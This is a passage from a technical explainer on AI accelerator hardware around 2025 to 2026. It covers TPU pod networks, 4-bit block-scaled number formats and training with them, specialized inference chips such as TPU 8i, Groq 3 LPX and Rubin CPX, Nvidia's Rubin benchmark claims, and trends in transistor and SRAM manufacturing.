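Model designers also continue to reduce the traffic. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights that compresses each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts. Sending a token to one expert then takes a quarter of the bandwidth. Nvidia used the saving to give the model four times as many experts and send each token to four times as many of them. It expected this to improve accuracy while using about the same resources.

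### Google's pods

Google connects far more chips, but less directly. Since TPU v4, each chip in its training systems has linked to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid. Links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, making the grid a torus. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google assembles these systems, called pods. Each rack holds 64 chips, connected by copper links in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Optical fibers run from the cube's six faces to optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fiber into another. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is far too slow for routing individual messages, so Google sets them once for each job.

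The switches' mirrors also let Google connect a spare cube when one breaks down. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes to spare. In TPU v4 systems, the optical equipment made up less than 5% of the cost and less than 3% of the power.

| | GB200 NVL72 | Ironwood pod |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 9,216 |
| HBM | 13.4 TB | 1,770 TB |
| Link bandwidth per chip, one way | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
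| Bandwidth between two halves of the system, per chip in one half | 900 GB/s | 17 GB/s |
| Longest route | Through one switch | 32 links |

A torus works well for data parallelism, because chips can add up weight corrections by passing them around rings of neighbors. All-to-all traffic is harder because much of it has to cross the middle of the system. Even in a 64-chip Ironwood cube, the links between the two halves provide only about 100 gigabytes per second per chip. Google can speed up all-to-all traffic by changing the connections between cubes. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues measured 63% higher all-to-all throughput on 128 TPU v4 chips after "twisting" the torus, which shortens the longest routes.

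The pod is better for training one model on thousands of chips, while the rack is better when a model's experts are spread over a few dozen chips. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip pods at once, and 93% of the time went to useful work. Google chose a different network for its 2026 inference chip, the TPU 8i.

### How 4-bit block-scaled formats work

Blackwell also supports 4-bit numbers. The GB200 computes with them four times as fast as with 16-bit numbers and twice as fast as with FP8. Each has a sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The format is useful only if small groups of numbers share a scale factor.

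MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one 8-bit scale factor for each block of 32 values, and this factor has to be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one for each block of 16 values and stores it in the FP8 format E4M3, which also allows factors between powers of two, such as 0.5625. NVFP4 also uses a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix to keep the block factors within E4M3's range. Including the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

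Suppose a block contains 3.3, 2.3, −1.2 and 0.3, with zeros elsewhere. Dividing by the ideal factor would turn the largest value into 6, so that factor is 3.3/6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to round it up to 1, since 0.5 would turn 3.3 into 6.6, which is out of range. NVFP4 can use 0.5625, assuming for simplicity that the matrix-wide factor is 1. The program divides each value by the factor and rounds the result to the nearest 4-bit number. Multiplying that number by the factor gives the value that the chip effectively uses.

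| Original | MXFP4 stores | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 stores | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.375 |
| 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.25 |
| −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

MXFP4 does badly here because it never uses 4 or 6. If the largest value were exactly 6, both formats would use a factor of 1 and give the same results.

### Training in 4 bits

Nvidia tested NVFP4 in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. Most of the model's attention layers had been replaced with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed amount of memory instead of a growing KV cache. Plain rounding to NVFP4 made training diverge, so Nvidia used four additional techniques:

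- **Sensitive layers in 16 bits.** About 16% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stayed in bfloat16.
- **Random rounding of gradients.** The program rounds 2.2 to 2 with a probability of 80% and to 3 with a probability of 20%. The average is still 2.2, so the errors do not build up in one direction.
- **Spreading out large values.** Before calculating the weight corrections, the program multiplies both matrices by a rotation that mixes neighboring values. A pair such as 8 and 0 becomes 5.7 and 5.7, which is easier to store in 4 bits. The two rotations cancel in the product.
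- **Square blocks for weights.** The backward pass uses the weights in transposed form. With blocks along one row, a weight would round to different values in the two passes. Blocks of 16 × 16 give the same value in both.

The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored two to three percentage points lower on two coding tests, a gap Nvidia suspects was noise.

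A 1.5% gap in loss may still matter. On a model with 8 billion weights, the loss was 1.5% above bfloat16 with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4's loss. The 16-bit layers also reduce the gain in speed. If 16% of the arithmetic runs at 16-bit speed and the rest runs four times as fast, the total time is 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the 16-bit time. FP8 throughout would take 0.5, so on a GB200 the layers would run about 1.35 times as fast as in FP8, instead of twice as fast.

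Nvidia has since used the method for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports training a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. A full 16-bit run for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia instead continued training in bfloat16 for 74 billion tokens from three points in the run. The average difference in loss from the original run was below 0.4%.

Training diverged twice. The first time, Nvidia had also reduced the precision used to add up gradients in the output layer, and reversing this change solved the problem. Nvidia did not find the cause of the second divergence, which came after about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to bfloat16 at that point did not prevent it, so 4-bit rounding was probably not the immediate cause, but the earlier 4-bit training could still have contributed. Nvidia avoided the divergence by going back to an earlier version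 of the model, lowering the learning rate sooner and shortening the run.

Another side effect, reported in *Nemotron 3 Super*, is that the corrections for 7% of the weights were exactly zero by the end of the model's 25-trillion-token run. In a smaller test model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as bfloat16 did.

Researchers are still reducing the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut it from 0.94% to 0.59% by treating unusually large values separately. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined several recent techniques and trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. The gap to bfloat16 was just under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.81% for an MoE model with 30 billion. Even with these techniques, the smaller model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer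 used 4 bits. They found that weaker methods often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Short experiments can therefore reveal methods that fail outright, but they cannot reliably identify the best one for a long run.

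## 2025 to 2026: separate chips for training and for generating text

Google offered Ironwood and Nvidia offered the GB200 for both training and inference. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of chips meant only for generating text, and in April Google announced one TPU for training and another for inference. Language models had begun to write far more text for each request, and generating text needs a different balance of arithmetic, memory and links between chips than training does.

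### Why agents need faster decode

Early chatbots read a question and wrote an answer. A reasoning model first writes a long series of intermediate steps. An agent also calls tools, such as a search engine or a compiler, and reads the results before it continues. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter, in which agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

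Each step also adds to the text that the next step has to read. Servers avoid most of this repeated prefill by keeping the KV cache from the previous step, a technique called prefix caching. Suppose an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B starts with 20,000 tokens of code and takes 50 steps, each time reading 1,000 tokens of tool results and writing 500. On an H100 with no other users, and leaving out attention, the times are roughly as follows:

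| | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, if the model rereads everything at each step | 2.9 million | 47 s |
| Prefill with prefix caching | 70,000 | 1.1 s |
| Decode | 25,000 | 120 s |

Batching would not make this agent finish sooner. Some customers pay a lot for speed. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* notes that Anthropic charges six times its regular price for a fast mode.

### Google's TPU 8t and 8i

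*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the two chips. The TPU 8t, for training, does more arithmetic, while the TPU 8i, for inference and reinforcement learning, has more memory of both kinds.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak | 12.6 petaFLOPS | 10.1 petaFLOPS |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per byte | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |
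| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network | Torus of 9,600 chips | Boardfly, up to 1,024 active chips |

With 4-bit weights, decode for a single user does only about four operations per byte, so most of the multipliers sit idle on either chip, but a smaller share of the 8i's cost goes to them. ServeTheHome reports that Google said at the Hot Chips conference that it made two chips partly because unused circuits take up area and part of the power budget.

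Google tripled the SRAM so that more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. This helps only with short contexts or with caches spread over many chips. At DeepSeek-V3's 70,272 bytes per token, one chip's 384 megabytes of SRAM hold the cache for about 5,500 tokens, and the cache for a single 128K-token context would fill the SRAM of 24 chips.

The 8i also has a circuit that combines partial results from different cores and chips, a step that a model split among many chips has to repeat for every token. It sits beside the network links, so the data do not have to travel to the compute dies or through HBM. Gupta and Mugazambi say this cuts on-chip delay by a factor of five. The circuit replaces Ironwood's SparseCores, which the 8t keeps for irregular memory lookups.

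Google puts the 8t's training performance per dollar at up to 2.7 times Ironwood's, and the 8i's inference performance per dollar at up to 1.8 times. Both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. These figures reflect newer manufacturing, 4-bit arithmetic and other improvements as well as specialization. Measuring the effect of specialization alone would require a comparison with a general-purpose chip of the same generation, which Google did not build.

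### Sixteen hops or seven

In a torus, a message can go around each ring in either direction, so the farthest chip is half a ring away. For 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, the longest route is

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

Long routes matter little for training, which mostly sends data between neighboring chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the next layer cannot start until the slowest message arrives.

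The 8i's Boardfly network has three levels. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical links connect each of the 36 groups directly to every other. A board has 16 external links and uses 11 of them within its group. The remaining five on each of eight boards give the group 40 links, enough to reach the other 35 groups. In the worst case, a message takes one hop across its board, one to another board and one across that board to reach the right optical link. It then takes one hop to the destination group and up to three more inside it:

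3 + 1 + 3 = 7 hops

The average route between two randomly chosen chips shortens less, from 8 hops in the torus to between 5 and 6 in Boardfly, by a rough count. Google reports up to 50% lower latency for programs that communicate heavily. The drawback is that a Boardfly pod has about a ninth as many chips as the 8t's torus.

### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia's text-generating chip came from Groq, which Jonathan Ross founded in 2016 after working on Google's first TPU. In December 2025 Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq. StorageReview calls it an acquisition, but PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of day this year* describes it as a non-exclusive technology license.

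The Groq 3 chip keeps weights in 500 megabytes of SRAM and has no HBM. The SRAM delivers 150 terabytes per second, nearly eight times the 19.2 that Nvidia now lists for a Rubin GPU's HBM. The chip can do 1.2 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic, which is only 8 operations for each byte the SRAM delivers. Each 8-bit weight takes two operations per token, so about four tokens at a time are enough to keep the multipliers busy, whereas the first TPU had to use each weight about 1,350 times to do so.

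The compiler schedules every operation in advance. Data move across the chip in a straight line, one position per clock cycle, so a value needed ten positions away arrives ten cycles later, and the compiler schedules the instruction that uses it for that cycle. The chip therefore needs no caches, queues or circuits for settling conflicts, and a given program takes the same time on every run. The compiler also schedules the links between chips, so messages don't carry addresses.

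The drawback is limited capacity, since the 256 chips in an LPX rack have only 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. DeepSeek R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, has 669 billion weights outside its attention layers and other small parts. In 8-bit form, these weights fill slightly more than five racks, or over 1,300 chips, whereas three Rubin GPUs can store the whole model. KV caches would make the problem worse because they grow with the context.

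Nvidia's solution is to divide each layer between two kinds of chip. For every new token, Rubin GPUs read the KV cache and calculate attention. They send the result to the LPX, which runs the expert layers and sends its output back for the next layer's attention. The LPX racks therefore need to hold only the weights, which do not grow with the context. In seven open models that StorageReview examined, the layers suited to the LPX made up 95% to 99% of each model's size.

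The transfers are small, but there is little time for them. A 61-layer model generating 500 tokens per second has about 33 microseconds per layer for attention, the experts and both transfers.

The LPX can also do speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This check uses each weight for several tokens, much as prefill does. The LPX would run the small model, and the GPUs would run the large one.

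In August 2026 Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production and said it ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens per second with a 100,000-token context, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's result came from a private test service, while the competitors' came from services open to customers. Still, a single Rubin GPU, which reads memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, would need 1.6 milliseconds just to read 31 billion 8-bit weights, which limits it to about 620 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Nvidia's larger claim, that adding LPX gives up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-weight models, is a projection, according to its product page.

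### Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill

Nvidia had first planned a specialized chip for the other stage, prefill. Operators were already running prefill on some GPUs and decode on others, and Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, argued that this arrangement could reach its full potential only with different hardware for each stage. Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, was a single-die GPU for prefill with 30 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* explains that the chip could do without the bandwidth of HBM because prefill is limited by arithmetic.

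By March 2026 the Groq chip had replaced CPX in Nvidia's plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*. Later that year the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had restarted the project with a different design. According to a Chinese news report, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new CPX has 168 gigabytes of HBM4, nearly the arithmetic speed of a standard Rubin and the same maximum power of 2,300 watts. Kuo expects production to begin in early 2027.

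The CPX would calculate the KV cache and send it over Ethernet to a Rubin GPU for decode. This split is much less sensitive to delay than the one between Rubin and LPX, because the transfer happens once per prompt instead of in every layer for every token. At 200 gigabytes per second, the rate of Rubin's network cards, a 128K-token cache for DeepSeek-V3 takes about 0.05 seconds to send.

Kuo estimates that reading input and building caches make up more than half of all inference work, and says Nvidia recommends one CPX for each Rubin GPU. If this is right, prefill remains important despite the rise of agents, whose users mostly wait for decode. But the redesign weakens the original case for CPX, because the chip now has HBM4 and almost the same arithmetic speed and power as a standard Rubin. It differs mainly in having less memory and slower links.

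### What Nvidia changed in the Rubin GPU

Rubin itself still handles training, prefill and decode. Nvidia kept most of Blackwell's design and made changes aimed at particular bottlenecks.

In Y = WX, each entry of Y is a sum of K products, where K is the number of columns in W. When engineers split a layer among many GPUs, each GPU often calculates fewer entries of Y, but K stays large. Rubin's Tensor Cores process twice as many of the K products per clock cycle as Blackwell's, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two. Enlarging the block of entries calculated at once would instead have left more of the hardware idle on small slices.

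**Exponentials.** With Rubin's faster 16-bit exponentials, the 128 × 128 block of attention scores that took a B200 multiprocessor 1,024 cycles would take 256.

**Attention over long contexts.** Rubin's 2:4 sparsity for attention scores nearly halves the work of the softmax and the product that follows it. In the earlier example, scores of 1, 3, 5 and 4 and values of 8, 2, 6 and 4 gave an output of 4.97. If the chip keeps only the two largest scores, the output becomes (32 × 6 + 16 × 4)/48 = 5.33. The error is small when the dropped scores are low, but it could be large when four neighboring tokens are equally relevant. NVIDIA calls this use of sparsity safe, but Ibarra and colleagues noted in July 2026 that the company had published no accuracy figures. They added that the early Rubin benchmarks did not appear to use the feature.

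**Reading weights.** Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. A block of 512 weights shares one table, which takes 64 bits, so the total is

3 + 64/512 = 3.125 bits per weight

The Tensor Core looks up the values during the multiplication. For a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of the open model Kimi K3, the storage is

- at 4.5 bits (NVFP4): 2.8 trillion × 4.5/8 = 1,575 gigabytes, which takes six Rubin GPUs
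- at 3.125 bits: 2.8 trillion × 3.125/8 = 1,094 gigabytes, which takes four

If reading weights is the only limit on speed, decode could be up to 1.44 times as fast. But the multiplication runs at FP8 speed, half that of 4-bit arithmetic, so the format does little to speed up prefill. Its effect on accuracy is also uncertain. The eight values can be placed wherever a block's weights are most common, whereas 4-bit numbers have fixed spacing. But NVFP4 adapts its scale to every 16 weights, while here 512 weights share a table.

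Rubin spends less time than Blackwell waiting between steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert's weights are at a different address. On Blackwell, a program had to rewrite a small record in memory before loading the next expert, while on Rubin it can put the new address directly in the copy instruction. Rubin can also start parts of the next kernel before the previous one has finished, and its GPUs exchange fewer messages to confirm that data have arrived.

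Programmers can adopt most of these changes gradually because Rubin runs kernels written for Blackwell, although those kernels need tuning to reach full speed. By contrast, kernels that used the H100's matrix instructions did not run on Blackwell.

### Nvidia's tenfold claim

In May 2026 NVIDIA (2026) promised ten times the agent throughput of the previous generation. In July the cloud company CoreWeave published measurements that seemed to support this. A Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1 produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, at about 150 tokens per second for each user.

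However, the GB200 figures came from 2025, and the GB200's software had improved since. Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300, an improved Blackwell. Rubin generated about 2 times as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about 4 times as many near 200. At 300 it generated 5.4 times as many, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast. Rubin's lead in cost per token was smaller because a Rubin GPU costs more to own and run, by their estimate $3.57 per hour compared with $2.36 for a GB300.

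The comparison may still understate what Rubin can do. CoreWeave used a pre-production rack and short prompts, and Rubin's software was new. DeepSeek R1 is also too small to make much use of Rubin's extra memory bandwidth and capacity.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a set of standard tests called MLPerf. The training test measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target quality (MLCommons, *Benchmark Suite Results*). In the November 2026 round, the DeepSeek-V3 test took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs (entry 6.1-0116) and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300 GPUs (entry 6.1-0030), according to the MLCommons entries listed by NVIDIA (2026).

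| Test in 2026 | Rubin's advantage over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| MLPerf Training, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 times per GPU |
| MLPerf Training, six other models | 1.4 to 1.6 times per GPU |
| MLPerf Inference, 72 GPUs | 1.95 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 as an agent | 11 times per kilowatt |

The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu reported the third result, from September, in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). In the same round, Nvidia's software alone made its existing hardware up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round.

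The last row is a provisional result from Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. With every user receiving at least 50 tokens per second, 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, and 48 GB300s produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts, so the tenfold claim is correct for this test. But the Rubin system handled 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 system only 48, or one per GPU. The GB300 was probably near its top speed per user with this model, where the ratio between the two systems grows quickly, as it did in the SemiAnalysis comparison. At a lower speed per user, the gap would probably be smaller.

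A buyer who mainly trains models can therefore expect Rubin to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast, roughly in line with its doubled Tensor Core speed. The gains could be much larger for agents that need fast answers from very large models. Google (2026) entered its older Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in the November training round, so the results don't show how Google's new chip compares.

### How far to specialize

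The operator of a data center with two kinds of chip has to predict how much of each it will need. Suppose half of the capacity is for prefill and half for decode. If the work shifts to 60% decode, the decode chips are full while the prefill chips are only two thirds busy. Total output is then 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of what interchangeable chips with the same efficiency would deliver. The specialized chips have to be 20% more efficient to match that output, and a larger shift raises that figure.

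Google limited this risk by making two similar TPUs that can both train and serve models and run the same programs. Nvidia took a larger risk with LPX, which cannot replace a GPU if demand for fast tokens turns out to be small. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* lists utilization, cost and the range of supported models as the main things still to test. Nvidia is also making a separate GPU for scientific simulation, which uses ordinary arithmetic units more than AI does. This GPU has more than 50,000 of these units, called CUDA cores, compared with 28,672 in the standard Rubin, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores*.

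Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* calls LPX Nvidia's answer to Cerebras, an American company that takes the use of SRAM much further. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole, adding wires across the gaps between dies and using spare cores to replace defective ones. The result is a single chip of 46,225 square millimeters, more than 50 times the reticle limit. The 2024 version has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second. Data can travel between thousands of cores without leaving the silicon, so decode is very fast. Cerebras can also load a new model at any time. But a 2.8-trillion-weight model that takes up 1,575 gigabytes would need 36 wafers, compared with six Rubin GPUs.

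The start-up Taalas makes chips that cannot load a new model. Its first, announced in February 2026, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, with some SRAM for KV caches and small adjustments to the model. The chip is fast partly because it does not fetch weights from a separate memory. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, while an H100 reading 16-bit weights for the same model cannot exceed 209. Part of the gain comes from storing weights in 3 and 6 bits, which Taalas acknowledges made the answers somewhat worse. At the same density, a model with 2.8 trillion weights would take 350 chips.

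Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in about two months by changing only two of the metal layers. That makes the design cheaper to update than most, but customers still have to buy new chips for every new model. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that DeepSeek R1 was no longer widely used, a year and a half after its release. Unlike GPUs bought to run R1, chips with R1's weights in their wiring could not run its successors.

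## 2022 to 2026: what the newest transistors still offer

Taalas made its first chip on a 6-nanometer process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has run since 2020, yet the chip generates text many times faster than GPUs with newer transistors. For that one task, the design mattered more than several years of progress in manufacturing. But most chips must run more than one model, and their designers still pay for newer processes. The gains from each new process have become smaller and less even, with logic circuits still shrinking while SRAM hardly does.

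### From fins to stacked transistors

A transistor's gate controls whether current can flow through a strip of silicon called the channel. If the channel is very short, the voltage at its far end can pull current through even when the gate is off. Manufacturers have therefore wrapped the gate around more and more of the channel.

Until about 2011 the channel lay flat beneath the gate. Intel then raised it into a thin vertical fin with the gate on three sides, which reduced leakage. Making a transistor stronger requires more fins, which can only be added whole. To make circuits more compact, manufacturers cut the fins per transistor from three or four to one or two, so they had few left to remove.

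Gate-all-around transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, each a few nanometers thick, and the gate surrounds every sheet. Designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022, and Intel and TSMC followed in 2025. Their main limit is the area they take up. Digital circuits use two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite gate voltages. The two sit side by side, and the insulating gap between them takes up space.

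A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one type of transistor on top of the other. This could roughly halve the area, but the lower transistor can be damaged by the heat needed to make the upper one, and it is hard to reach with wires. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes work by three companies. Samsung stacked transistors with three sheets each and placed their gates 42 nanometers apart, the closest spacing so far. Intel built working inverters, the simplest logic circuit, with gates 45 nanometers apart. IBM made a lower transistor that survives more than 900 °C, so engineers can build a normal silicon transistor on top of it.

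IBM has also announced a complete CFET process, which it calls a 0.7-nanometer technology and makes by bonding two wafers. It offers up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency than IBM's 2-nanometer process, according to Shilov (2026) in *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology*. IBM does research and no longer manufactures chips in volume, so its announcement gives little indication of when such chips will be on sale. The Belgian research center imec also expects CFETs to become practical at the 0.7-nanometer node, and its roadmap continues to a 0.3-nanometer node in 2038, according to Shilov (2026) in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

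### Gains per process and gains per chip

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips for other companies, including Nvidia. It compares each process with an earlier one. The figures below come from its website, AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* and an announcement by TSMC (2026). A customer can't get the full speed increase and the full power reduction at the same time.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density | Production |
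|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× (logic) | 2018 |
| N3E | N5 | +18% | −34% | 1.3× | 2023 |
| N2P | N3E | +18% | −36% | 1.15× | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | +8% to 10% | −15% to 20% | up to 1.1× | 2026 or 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× (logic) | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | | | 1.06× | 2029 |

Density figures in the table that are not labeled as logic are for a typical chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. The date for A16 is uncertain because the symposium's highlights give the fourth quarter of 2026, while TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports a delay to 2027.

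TSMC's competitors quote gains of a similar size. Intel says its 18A process offers up to 15% more performance per watt and 30% more density than its predecessor, Intel 3. An improved version, 18A-P, is 9% faster than 18A at equal power. Samsung said in 2023 that its 2-nanometer process would be 12% faster or 25% more efficient than its 3-nanometer process, and would take 5% less area.

AI chips have improved much faster. Nvidia made the H100 on an improved version of N5 and makes Rubin on N3P, which is slightly better than N3E. TSMC's figures imply that moving the same design from N5 to N3P would give about 1.35 times the density and 1.6 to 1.7 times the work per watt.

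| | Rubin (2026) relative to the H100 (2022) |
|---|---|
| Silicon area of the main dies | about 2 times |
| Transistors | 4.2 times |
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 4 times |
| Speed in the shortest format each supports | up to 25 times |
| Maximum power | 3.3 times |

Speed at 16 bits rose almost exactly in line with the number of transistors, but per watt it rose by a factor of only 1.2. That is less than the new process allows, probably because Rubin also uses power for much faster memory and links. The advertised 25-fold gain depends mainly on 4-bit numbers, and newer transistors account for a small part of it.

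### Power from the back of the wafer

A chip normally receives power and signals through layers of wiring above the transistors. Power enters at the top and passes down through thinner and thinner wires, which lose voltage and take up space that signal wires could use. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring as before. It then bonds the wafer face down to another wafer, grinds away nearly all the silicon behind the transistors, and builds thick power wires there.

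Large AI dies benefit because they draw high currents. If all of Rubin's 2,300 watts reached the transistors at 0.75 volts, the current would be about 3,000 amperes, and a resistance of 30 millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by 90 millivolts. The voltage also dips when thousands of multipliers start at once, so designers have to supply a higher voltage than the circuits need.

Intel measured these dips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* gives the results. The largest was over 90 millivolts on Intel 3, which delivers power from the front, and under 10 on 18A, which delivers it from the back. Suppose the circuits need 0.75 volts. The first chip then has to receive 0.84 volts and the second 0.76. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the second uses

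1 − (0.76/0.84)² ≈ 18% less energy

This is close to Intel's own figure of up to 15% less power, or a 5% to 6% higher clock speed. Circuit blocks also took up 11% less area. Intel reports a much larger gain, 30% higher frequency at 0.5 volts, when the comparison includes the change from fins to nanosheets.

Backside power makes chips harder to cool, because the silicon left behind the transistors is too thin to spread heat sideways. The chips that gain most from backside power are also the hottest. TSMC therefore delivers power from the front in A14 and A13, which suit phones, and from the back in A16 and a 2029 process called A12, which are meant for AI and other high-performance chips.

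### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

The usual SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters that keep each other's outputs steady, and two more transistors connect them to the wires used for reading and writing. The two halves of the cell have to match closely, but random structural differences between very small transistors can unbalance it, so that it loses its bit during a read or fails to change during a write. Manufacturers shrank logic partly by removing fins, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor.

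TSMC's memory cell shrank from about 0.07 square micrometers on N16 to 0.027 on N7 and 0.021 on N5. It stayed at 0.021 on N3E, although logic became much denser. Nanosheets have allowed some further shrinking. A 2-nanometer TSMC memory listed by the VLSI Symposium holds 37.4 megabits per square millimeter, counting the area of the circuits around the cells. A16 increases density by another 8% to 10%, according to Wccftech. At 10% per generation, density would take about seven generations to double.

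At 37.4 megabits per square millimeter, an 800-square-millimeter die filled entirely with SRAM would hold 3.7 gigabytes. A 2.8-trillion-weight model that takes 1,575 gigabytes would fill about 420 such dies. Designers of SRAM-based chips like Groq's cannot rely on new processes to reduce the number of chips per model. Cerebras has already gained little SRAM from moving to a newer process. Its 2021 wafer, made on a 7-nanometer process, had 2.6 trillion transistors and 40 gigabytes of SRAM. The 5-nanometer version of 2024 has 54% more transistors but only 10% more SRAM, although that was partly a design choice.

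CFETs could help more, because the gap between n-type and p-type transistors takes up much of an SRAM cell. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reports that IBM's improvement is 40% for SRAM and 50% for logic. Even a 40% improvement would not be enough to move large models out of DRAM.

### New channels and new wires

A shorter gate can control the channel only if the channel is also thinner. Silicon conducts poorly when it is only about 3 nanometers thick, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide form smooth sheets three atoms thick that still conduct well. Making good electrical contact with such a sheet is difficult, as is producing it without defects across a whole wafer.

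In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML presented transistors of both types made from these materials, with contacts 50 nanometers apart. James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that the gates were 28 nanometers long and 94% of the devices worked. The three organizations used standard production equipment and full-size wafers, while earlier laboratory devices were often made without them. But they had to transfer the second material onto the wafer in small pieces, and 94% is far too low for a chip with billions of transistors. The insulation between gate and channel was also electrically about 2 nanometers thick, roughly twice as thick as in a modern silicon transistor, which weakens the gate's control.

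Copper wires have a similar problem when they are thin. Each needs a lining to keep copper atoms out of the surrounding insulator. As the wire narrows, the lining takes up a larger share of it, and electrons scatter more often off the walls. Ruthenium is less affected by this scattering and needs little or no lining. Intel combined ruthenium wires with air gaps, because air gives a lower capacitance than any solid insulator. In Intel's tests, capacitance fell by up to 35% and the resistance of vertical connections by up to 50%, but the circuits became only about 2% faster. The new wires replace only the narrowest layers, so they do little to reduce the energy needed to send data across a large die.

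Other researchers want to build transistors within the wiring layers, above the finished logic. These layers cannot withstand much more than 400 °C, which rules out ordinary silicon processing. Oxide semiconductors, long used in display screens, can form at lower temperatures. Transistors made from them leak very little, which suits them to memory cells, but they are too slow to replace the silicon logic. SemiWiki lists oxide transistors for dense three-dimensional DRAM among the highlights of the December 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting. In AI chips, they could provide memory directly above the multipliers without using any of their area.

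### Cost per transistor and the case for 12 nanometers

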